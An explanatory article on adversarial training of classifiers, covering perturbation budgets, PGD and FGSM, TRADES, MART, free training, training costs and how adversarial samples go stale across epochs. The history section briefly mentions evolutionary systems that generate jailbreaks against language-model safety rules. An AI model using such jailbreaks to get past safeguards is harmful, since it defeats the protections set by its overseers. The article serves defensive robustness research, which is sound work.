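# Training classifiers on samples generated against the model itself: effects on diversity and robustness

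## What does it mean to train a classifier on samples made against itself?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers usually train it on labelled examples collected beforehand. During training, they can also search for inputs that the current version of the classifier gets wrong and add them to the examples. The best-known form of this is adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm alters each training input, within a set limit, to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. The classifier then trains on the altered input with its original label. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but researchers have also applied the idea to text and to the filters that protect language models.

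### Basic terms

A toy sentiment classifier can illustrate the terms. It ignores common words such as "film" and "direction", assigns each remaining word a number called a weight, and adds the weights to get a score. It predicts "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Suppose "incredible" has a weight of +2.0 and "masterful" a weight of +1.0. The review "An incredible film with masterful direction" then scores +3.0, so the classifier correctly predicts "positive". A neural network has far more weights and combines them in more complicated ways, but the same terms apply.

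The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on one labelled input. With two classes, a common choice is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. The review above has a loss of about 0.05. If it scored −0.8 instead, its loss would be about 1.17. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and shifts the weights to lower the loss on that batch. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

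The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. For the toy classifier, it consists of the inputs whose score is zero. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. For images, researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ∞ norm. If a linear classifier computes the score w·x + b, then changing every feature by at most ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The margin is therefore |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n features and an average absolute weight of m, the score can move by εmn, so when n is large, many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

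An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits and without changing its true label, so that the model misclassifies it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the natural input, x′ is the altered one, D is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget. The limit is meant to keep the change small enough that the true class stays the same, so the classifier's answer should stay the same too. What counts as small enough is an assumption, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, treats the choice of norm and radius as part of the model of the problem.

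For text, a common budget limits the number of words an attacker may replace with synonyms. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, describe the usual limit as 10 or 20 percent of the words, rounded up. The 20 percent limit allows two swaps in the six-word review above. Suppose the toy classifier gives "astonishing" a weight of −0.3 and "proficient" a weight of −0.5. Either swap alone leaves the score above zero. Both together give "An astonishing film with proficient direction", which scores −0.8, so the classifier labels a glowing review as negative. The original review therefore has a margin of two swaps. The weights are invented, but both replacements come from a longer film review printed in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), where they and one more flip a trained model's prediction.

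A generated sample must keep its true label, but swapping in words from a synonym list can change it. Training on such a sample with its original label would teach the classifier a wrong answer. Ivgi and Berant found that an earlier attack had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing", which reverses the meaning. They filter out unsuitable swaps, such as those that change a word's part of speech, and ask people to check the results.

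### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under attack. Ideally, "under attack" would mean under every perturbation within the budget, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) define it for images in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. But checking every perturbation is computationally intractable. The same problem arises with text. For a collection of film reviews averaging 242 words, Ivgi and Berant estimate that there are roughly 2 × 10⁶⁴ permitted rewrites.

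In practice, researchers run a particular attack and count the inputs on which it fails. If the attack changes the classifier's prediction on a review whose label still holds, the classifier is not robust on that review. If the attack fails, a better search may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. For example, an attack that tries one swap at a time would miss the error on the toy review even under a budget of two, but an attack that tries pairs would find it. Because a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it, any reported value should include the attack and the budget.

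Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure. Attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Under gradient masking, the model's gradients (the slopes that an attack follows toward higher loss) no longer lead to the errors that remain. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to design attacks for the specific defence being tested. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a check on the attack. The evaluator builds a near-copy of the defended model, plants an adversarial example in it, and runs the attack. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the original model is weak evidence of robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes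 a recurring pattern in which robustness claims fail under stronger attacks.

### Four ways to obtain extra samples

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. Amerehi and Healy (2025) classify adversarial training as one form of it in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*. The forms differ in whether they use the classifier to alter the examples and, if they do, which version of it they use.

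Fixed augmentation produces variants by a rule that does not depend on the classifier, such as random crops and mirror images for photographs or random synonyms for text. The toy review might become "An amazing film with skilled direction". If those words have weights of +1.5 and +0.5, the new sample scores +2.0, and the classifier already gets it right. Its loss is only about 0.13, so training on it changes the weights very little. Random substitution could also pick "astonishing" and "proficient", but only by chance. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) objected that image deformations of this kind are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has learned. However, crops and shifts do resemble what a classifier will encounter in use, whereas adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally,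 as Goodfellow and colleagues noted.

Offline adversarial augmentation generates examples once, against a frozen classifier. In Ivgi and Berant's procedure, developers train a model, run an attack against it on each training example, give the results their original labels, and train a new model on the old and new examples together. The toy review now adds "An astonishing film with proficient direction", labeled "positive", to the training set. That sentence stays in the set even after the new model handles it easily. It reflects a weakness of the old model, which the new one may not share.

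Online adversarial augmentation repeats the attack during training, against the current weights. Ivgi and Berant fill half of each batch with original examples and half with fresh attacks on the current model. The toy review may therefore contribute a different sentence in every epoch, such as "An astonishing film with proficient direction" at first and "A remarkable film with expert direction" once the classifier has learned the earlier pair of words. If no permitted variant fools the model, the search can return the one for which the model gives the true label the lowest probability, so that training continues on the hardest sample found. Generating samples this way takes a lot of computation because every search runs the classifier many times.

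People can also write the samples. For *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) paid workers to try to fool a live sentiment model, in one condition by editing a sentence from a real review. Five other people then labelled each result. Someone who starts from the toy review might write "Masterful only at wasting an incredible cast". The toy classifier has no weight for "wasting", so it scores the sentence +3.0 and classifies it as positive, though it is clearly negative. Swapping in synonyms would not produce this sentence. It lies outside any reasonable ε, and its true label differs from that of the original review, so other people must label it. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, organise such work into rounds, each against the best models then available. In this method, called dynamic adversarial data collection, the target changes between rounds, far less often than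 in online augmentation.

### The moving target

Online samples target the errors that the model makes now, but training on them moves the decision boundary and so changes which inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose that in the toy classifier, one update on "An astonishing film with proficient direction" raises the weights of "astonishing" and "proficient" by 1.0 each. Suppose also that "remarkable" and "expert" have weights of −0.1 each, "competent" −0.2 and "dull" −0.4.

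| Review | True label | Score before the update | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incredible film with masterful direction | positive | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| An astonishing film with proficient direction | positive | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| A remarkable film with expert direction | positive | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Competent direction but a dull film | negative | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Proficient direction but a dull film | negative | −0.9 | +0.1 |

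The update fixes the classifier's error on the sample that prompted it. The classifier still gets the "remarkable" variant wrong, and since that is now the worst variant of its review, the next search will find it. The last row, "Proficient direction but a dull film", is one swap away from a negative review, and the classifier got it right before the update. Now that "proficient" counts as praise, the classifier gets it wrong. A sample set made before the update would not contain this new adversarial example.

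When a classifier is trained on samples made against itself, the training data change with the model's weights instead of staying fixed as in ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues described their method as one in which "we continually update our supply of adversarial examples" to resist the current model. They also noted that a training step cannot account for how the attack will change in response to the new weights, because the attack uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, and the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Each step corrects the model on the latest samples, and its effect on the attack appears only when the next samples are generated.

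This process could reach weights that classify every permitted variant correctly, keep trading one error for another, or produce a model that withstands the particular search used in training but still makes other errors. Success is difficult partly because a robust decision boundary has to keep the whole region within ε of each training point on the correct side, while an ordinary boundary only has to separate the points themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a robust boundary can be much more complicated and that the network needs more capacity to represent it.

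### Three meanings of "robustness"

So far, "robustness" has meant robustness to worst-case perturbations, that is, whether any change within the budget fools this particular classifier. Researchers also use the word for at least two other properties.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to natural corruptions as a classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions it is likely to meet, weighted by how often they occur. Its image benchmark has 15 types of corruption, including motion blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) tests a textual counterpart, typing errors, by swapping, dropping or adding characters, or replacing them with those on neighbouring keys. Every model is tested on the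 same corrupted text, whereas an adversarial attack is run separately against each model.

Robustness to new data distributions is how well a classifier performs on inputs that nobody has tampered with but that come from a different source than its training data. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may have to judge medical or legal text, text from a different medium, or writing from a later period. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) lists all of these as natural shifts.

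The terms overlap in the literature. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), for example, treats adversarial attacks as a synthetic distribution shift. But robustness in one sense doesn't guarantee robustness in another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) describes measures of robustness to synthetic shifts as at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) discusses a trade-off in which adversarial training can reduce robustness to new distributions, and conditions under which it can help. A claim that training on adversarial samples "improves robustness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of robustness.

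### History

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the field to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. The modern work began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for barely visible changes that fooled image networks. They already trained on a pool of such examples, continually replacing part of it with new ones. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack fast enough to run throughout training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a min-max problem, minimising the loss at the worst permitted perturbation, and trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Around 2020 Potts, Kiela and their colleagues used human writers as the attackers, and in 2021 Ivgi and Berant applied online augmentation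 to word-substitution attacks. Attention has since moved to large language models. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper on adversarial machine learning, argues that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that progress had been slow even on small perturbations. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) surveys systems that generate jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules, by mutating and recombining earlier ones. The successful attacks become training data for the defence, and the improved defence changes which attacks succeed next.

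## How does adversarial training make its samples?

For the toy sentiment classifier, an attacker searches a short list of synonyms. In an image, every pixel can shift by any amount up to ε, so the search has to find a bad combination of changes without trying them all. Mądry and colleagues put the search and the training that follows it into one formula:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

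Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its true label and L for the loss. D is the distribution of labelled inputs, and E is the average over D. The perturbation δ lists one change for each coordinate of x, and S is the set of permitted perturbations. Under an ℓ∞ budget, S contains every δ whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can produce on a given input. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average of these losses. D is unknown, so in practice the average runs over batches of training examples.

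The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form, which are much older than deep learning, to the statistician Abraham Wald. They chose the formula because a low worst-case loss guarantees that no permitted perturbation fools the model. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, which an attack on a deep network only approximates.

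### One training step

The usual approximation is PGD-k, where k is the number of attack steps. One training step on a batch goes as follows.

1. Move each input to a random point within its perturbation budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each coordinate, which direction raises the loss. Move every coordinate by a small amount α in that direction.
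3. Project the result back into the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this means resetting any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken k steps.
5. Compute the loss on the finished samples with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y)) ),

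where x^t is the sample after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input and Π is the projection. FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, starts from the unaltered input and takes a single step of size ε.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The steps total 14, so a sample can reach the limit of its budget and then move along that boundary. Because the attack starts from a new random point each time an example is used in training, Mądry and colleagues saw no need to restart it several times within a batch.

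PGD could easily stop at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with none far above the rest. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will rarely find much higher losses. The experiment cannot rule out an isolated point of much higher loss that every run missed.

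### A two-feature example

For example, a linear classifier with two features might score an input x as w·x, with weights w = (1, −0.2), and predict +1 when the score is positive. The input x = (0.5, 0.3) has the label +1 and scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44, so the model classifies it correctly. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5.

To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. With α = 0.2, PGD moves from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.5) and then to (0.1, 0.7). The third step reaches (−0.1, 0.9), which the projection moves back to (0, 0.8). FGSM reaches the same point in one step because the gradient of a linear score has the same direction everywhere. The classifier gives (0, 0.8) a score of −0.16 and misclassifies it.

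At this score, the logistic loss used for the toy classifier is 0.776. Its gradient with respect to the weights is −0.54 times the sample, where 0.54 is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. A step with learning rate 1 therefore adds 0.54 × (0, 0.8) to the weights, which gives w ≈ (1, 0.232).

| Input | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3), the original | +0.44 | +0.57 |
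| (0, 0.8), worst sample for the old weights | −0.16 | +0.19 |
| (0, −0.2), worst sample for the new weights | +0.04 | −0.05 |

The new classifier gets the stored sample (0, 0.8) right, but its second weight is now positive, so an attacker should lower the second coordinate instead of raising it. A fresh attack returns (0, −0.2), which the new classifier gets wrong and the old one got right.

### Why the sample stays fixed during the update

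Changing the weights affects the worst-case loss directly, through the score of the current sample. It can also affect it indirectly, because a different sample may become the worst. The weight update in step 5 ignores the indirect effect and treats δ as a constant. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, which *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) puts simply: the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the objective at the point where the maximum occurs. If δ* is the worst perturbation, then

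∇_θ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

This is because δ* already maximizes the loss within the budget. Either a tiny change in δ leaves the loss unchanged to first order, or the changes that would raise it exceed the budget. So when the weights change very slightly, the resulting shift in the worst sample contributes nothing to the gradient.

In the two-feature example, a learning rate of 0.1 would move the second weight only to −0.157, and a fresh attack would return (0, 0.8) again. The worst sample changes to (0, −0.2) only when the second weight passes zero, which takes a learning rate of about 0.46. A learning rate of 1 moves the weight well past zero. The worst-case loss still falls, from 0.776 to 0.717, but the loss on the stored sample falls much further, to 0.605.

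The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the weights and that the attack has found the true maximum. For the plain gradient formula above, that maximum must also be unique. Deep networks don't reliably meet any of these conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that common network components put kinks in the loss, but argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. They also acknowledge that PGD finds only local maxima, but argue that if a sample fools the network, updating on it still makes progress against that sample. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a sample far from the worst case can make the weight update misleading, and that in practice people usually stop the attack early.

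A more serious problem arises when there is more than one worst-case sample. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case sample reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which this step increases the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

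A small change to the two-feature example shows how this can happen. Take the input (0.6, 0.3) and the weights (1, 0). The second coordinate has no effect on the score, so every sample from (0.1, −0.2) to (0.1, 0.8) ties for worst, with a score of 0.10. Suppose the attack returns (0.1, 0.8). The update at learning rate 1 gives weights of about (1.05, 0.38), and the new worst sample, (0.1, −0.2), scores only 0.03. A smaller learning rate lowers the worst score less, but still lowers it. When several samples tie for worst, the worst-case loss can rise whether the weights move along the gradient or against it. The proof of the corollary showed that moving along the gradient raises this loss, but its inference that moving against the gradient must lower it doesn't follow.

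A better update averages the gradients from (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.2), counting the latter four times as much. This leaves the second weight unchanged and raises only the first, which improves the worst score slightly, to 0.105. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly describes the remedy of Latorre and colleagues as collecting several adversarial examples for the same input and searching for the best combination of their gradients.

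Exact ties are presumably rare in a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with similar loss, which suggests that near-ties are common. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that their method gains robustness faster than PGD early in training and is more stable. They also report that PGD does better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, both very common, and that current theory cannot explain why. The usual justification for the update therefore has a gap, but the standard method works better than the theory predicts.

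### What the main variants change

FGSM training keeps the objective but replaces the k-step search with one step of size ε. This assumes that the loss rises in a straight line across the whole budget. The assumption holds exactly for the two-feature classifier but can be badly wrong for a deep network. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had 0 percent accuracy against PGD.

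"Free" adversarial training takes several attack steps per image but gets their gradients without extra computation. Normally, each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, pointed out that the backward pass for the weight update can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. Their method trains on each batch m times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation together each time. The next batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. To keep the total computation the same, they divide the number of epochs by m.

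The samples are always slightly out of date because each perturbation comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update. This did little harm in the CIFAR-10 tests. With each batch repeated eight times (m = 8), training took 785 minutes and the model reached 46.8 percent robust accuracy against PGD-20, compared with 5,418 minutes and 45.8 percent for PGD-7 training. Clean accuracy was about a point lower, at 86.0 percent, and it fell to 83.9 percent with m = 10. Researchers still use the method as a faster substitute for PGD training, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

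TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changes the training objective. The paper splits a classifier's robust error into natural error, on inputs it gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, on inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. In the paper's extreme example, the true label alternates along a line in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100 percent because an attacker can always push an input into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50 percent, and its robust error is the same because no attack can change its answer.

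TRADES gives each kind of error its own term. In the notation of *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ∈S KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ),

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The label enters only through the unaltered input. The attack looks for the sample whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the original, whatever the true label is. It cannot start from the original itself, where the divergence is zero and so is its gradient, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little random noise. Because the KL term never uses y, it can also be computed on unlabelled data.

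For the two-feature input, TRADES narrowly picks the same sample as before, (0, 0.8). The prediction there diverges from the original by 0.044, compared with 0.041 at the opposite corner of the budget, (1, −0.2), where the classifier gives the right answer a higher probability. TRADES thus penalises a change towards the right answer almost as heavily as a change away from it.

β controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3 to 81.7 percent. On a larger network with β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6 percent against a 20-step attack, compared with 47.0 percent for the model from Mądry and colleagues. Later comparisons found a smaller gap between the two methods. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) trained the same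 smaller network with each method and measured 50.2 percent for TRADES and 48.3 percent for PGD-10 training under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Some of the original lead probably came from differences other than the loss.

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) uses the ordinary attack on the true label. Its label term uses the altered input instead of the original. It multiplies a KL term like that of TRADES by one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label on the original input, so inputs that the model gets wrong have more influence on the update. The two-feature classifier gives the original input a 61 percent probability of being +1, so the factor is 0.39. If it gave the true label only 10 percent, the factor would be 0.9.

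All these methods use the same ε for every example. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) instead sets ε separately for each correctly classified input, based on its current margin. The two-feature input has a margin of 0.44 / 1.2 ≈ 0.37, so its sample would be about (0.13, 0.67), on the decision boundary, instead of (0, 0.8), on the wrong side. An input far from the boundary would get a larger ε, because the model would learn little from a perturbation of 0.5.

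Other methods keep ε as the target and vary the step size. Most base the step on how the loss behaves near the data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the input gradient at the start of a single attack step with the gradient at its end. If the two agree, the loss is nearly linear and a long step is safe, but if they disagree, the loss curves and a long step may overshoot its peak. The method sets the step to 0.02 / (1 − v), where v is a running measure of agreement that equals 1 for a perfectly linear loss, and caps it at 2ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the step is 0.04 when v is 0.5 and 0.02 when v is 0. Each pixel channel then gets a random step between zero and that value. Ordinary training already produces both gradients, so the rule adds almost no computation, though it sets the step for each batch using measurements from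 earlier ones.

On CIFAR-10, the rule almost always chose the longest permitted step, so adapting the step can have made little difference there. The rule mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. When Teymourian and colleagues removed it, robust accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 45.6 to 17.2 percent.

### What extra attack steps cost

According to Shafahi and colleagues, PGD-k training needs roughly k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much robustness this extra computation gave on CIFAR-10, testing every model against PGD-20.

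| Attack used in training | Training time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 435 | 93.18% | 22.3% |
| PGD-3 | 785 | 89.95% | 41.38% |
| PGD-5 | 1,140 | 85.24% | 43.55% |
| PGD-10 | 2,027 | 87.49% | 47.07% |

Each extra step added just under three hours to the training time. Going from one step to three raised robust accuracy by 19 points, while going from five to ten raised it by 3.5 points and took almost 15 hours longer. The PGD-10 run took 2,027 minutes, including 1,813 spent generating samples, compared with 55 minutes for ordinary training.

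How much longer adversarial training takes than ordinary training depends on the set-up. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) held the hardware and the number of epochs fixed and found that PGD-10 training took six to seven times as long, not eleven. They cut that time by a factor of up to 2.5 by training on unaltered images first and starting the attack later. Zheng and colleagues saved time by carrying perturbations over from one epoch to the next.

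Faster methods are hard to rank from their own papers, which use different networks and training schedules. *Fast is better than free* (2020), for instance, objected that free training still needed over ten hours on CIFAR-10, when ordinary training could take minutes. In You and Lee's comparison, free training took only 0.3 hours, about half as long as ordinary training. It reached 41.4 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, seven points below PGD-10 training, although Shafahi and colleagues had found the two about equal. The short run may explain part of the gap. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) tries to remove such differences in setup by running more than twenty fast methods on identical networks with the same training settings and no extra data.

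You and Lee's own proposal leaves the attack alone and changes the loss used for the weight update. They start from the fact that the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, is a convex function of the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Its curvature also has a known limit. This gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss:

L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²,

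where z and z′ are the logits for the original and the altered input, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The bound adds up the loss on the original, the change in loss that a straight-line estimate predicts, and a penalty for any movement of the logits. For the two-feature sample, with the score split evenly between two logits of opposite sign, these come to 0.497 + 0.235 + 0.045 = 0.777, just above the true adversarial loss of 0.776. Minimising the bound also pushes the model to keep its logits steady under attack, which You and Lee argue flattens the loss around each input.

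The tests used CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 network and one graphics card. Adding the bound to N-FGSM, a single-step method that starts from stronger random noise, raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2 to 47.0 percent and training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. Adding it to PGD-10 raised accuracy from 48.3 to 49.9 percent and training time from 2.34 to 2.64 hours. N-FGSM with the bound therefore closed more than half of the accuracy gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10 without the bound, in under a third of PGD-10's training time.

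The bound did not improve training with every attack. With FGSM-RS, which takes one FGSM step from a random start, it lowered robust accuracy from 43.3 to 38.5 percent. You and Lee's explanation is that FGSM-RS often produces poor adversarial examples, so the new loss smooths the model's behaviour around the wrong points.

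## How do the samples and the decision boundary change over epochs?

In the two-feature example, one large update made a stored adversarial sample harmless. Deep networks learn through many thousands of smaller updates, so a sample can stay effective for longer. This can reduce the computation needed for training, most of which goes to generating samples.

### How quickly samples go stale

Gupta and colleagues trained a large image network on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs with PGD-10, then attacked it with samples made against its own earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The finished model correctly classified 86.8 percent of unaltered test images and 48.5 percent of samples made against its final weights. It classified samples from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean images, but misclassified samples from later checkpoints more often. The error rate jumped sharply when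 the learning rate first dropped, after epoch 100. The learning rate scales each weight update, so after this tenfold drop the weights changed little, and samples made from then on targeted nearly the same model as the finished one.

The early samples may have been weak not only because of their age, but also because the checkpoints they were made against had had little time to become robust. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues attacked a robust network with samples made against independently trained copies. The network scored 86.7 percent on samples from a copy with ordinary training, 69.4 percent on samples from an adversarially trained copy, and 49.7 percent on samples made against itself. Samples made against the non-robust copy had almost no effect on the robust network, even though both models had finished training.

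### Starting the attack later

Early samples could still have been useful when they were new, by pushing the model towards better weights. Gupta and colleagues tested this by leaving them out. Their method, delayed adversarial training, starts with unaltered images and switches to PGD samples when the training loss levels off, meaning that an epoch's loss is within a set percentage of the average over the preceding few epochs. The results for the large network were as follows.

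| Method | Training time (hours) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial from the start | 14.7 | 86.8% | 48.5% |
| Delayed | 7.8 | 87.9% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial from the start, stopped early | 10.9 | 87.1% | 49.2% |
| Delayed, stopped early | 4.1 | 87.9% | 53.6% |

The early samples were therefore unnecessary. Delaying the attack made training 1.9 times faster on the full schedule, and speed-ups reached 2.5 times or more only when both methods also stopped early. The accuracy gain was less consistent. On a ResNet-50, robust accuracy was 41.1 percent with the delay and 41.0 percent without it.

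Switching from ordinary to adversarial samples after the learning rate had dropped lowered both clean and robust accuracy, because the updates were by then too small for the model to adapt to the new samples. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise against training a model to full convergence on ordinary samples before introducing adversarial ones.

*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in 100-epoch runs where the learning rate fell gradually instead of in steps. When adversarial training began after 20 epochs of ordinary training, robustness rose to a high level within about five epochs, or about ten for a vision transformer, a different type of network. Spending 10 to 30 percent of the epochs on ordinary training gave robust accuracy of 40.1 to 40.4 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for adversarial training throughout, and saved 8 to 25 percent of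 the time. With half the epochs spent on ordinary training, robust accuracy fell to 36.8 percent. A later switch leaves both fewer adversarial epochs and a lower learning rate, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit with an upper bound on the final model's adversarial risk, its expected loss under attack:

R_adv(h_T) ≤ (1/T) Σ R̂_t(h_t) + (L/T) Σ W₁(D_t, D_(t+1)) + O(√(log(1/η)/n)).

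Here h_t is the model in round t of T, D_t is the distribution of that round's training samples, and R̂_t is the average loss on those samples. L is an upper limit on how fast the loss can change with the input, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − η. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that samples from one distribution must move to match the other. The middle term therefore measures cumulative drift, the total change in the training samples from round to round. Wang and colleagues argue that starting with ordinary training reduces the effect of this drift, because the network learns features in which samples from later rounds look more alike.

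Wang and colleagues support this argument only with accuracy figures, not with measurements of the drift. Their derivation also assumes that the risk in the last round is no higher than the average over all rounds. The bound then holds even without the drift term, so the derivation cannot show that drift harms the model.

They cite an earlier result by Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, where drift does enter the proof. Shi and Liu relate the loss at each iteration to the loss on the final samples by adding up every shift in between. A late shift separates the final samples from nearly all the earlier ones, so it enters the sum more often. Their drift term is proportional to

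(1/T) Σ t · W(D_(t−1), D_t),

where W is again a Wasserstein distance. In a run of 100 iterations, a shift at iteration 90 counts nine times as much as an equal shift at iteration 10. This fits the finding that changing the training data early does little harm and changing it late does more. But an upper bound only limits how bad the result can be, so large drift need not produce a poor model.

### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

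Over shorter periods, samples keep most of their strength. Zheng and colleagues took a model partway through adversarial training and tested it on samples made against its checkpoints from the three preceding epochs. They divided the samples' effect on the current model by their effect on the checkpoints, measuring effect by errors in one test and by loss in another. Every ratio was above 0.93 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Samples made against models trained the same way with different random seeds transferred less well.

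Their method, ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples), uses this persistence to save attack steps. It stores each image's perturbation at the end of an epoch and starts the next epoch's attack from there, while keeping the total change within the original budget. Even one step per epoch adds up to a strong attack. At that rate, ten epochs on CIFAR-10 reached the same loss as a fresh 12-step attack, and 40 epochs on MNIST matched a fresh 35-step attack.

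Random cropping complicates reusing perturbations across epochs. Training code for CIFAR-10 usually pads each photograph by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random window of the original size, and sometimes mirrors it. The same position in the window can show a different part of the photograph in the next epoch, so a stored perturbation would land on the wrong pixels. ATTA reverses the crop and the mirroring after each attack and stores the perturbation in the coordinates of the padded photograph, so that the next epoch's crop applies to both. Zheng and colleagues tested this procedure on CIFAR-10 with one attack step per epoch.

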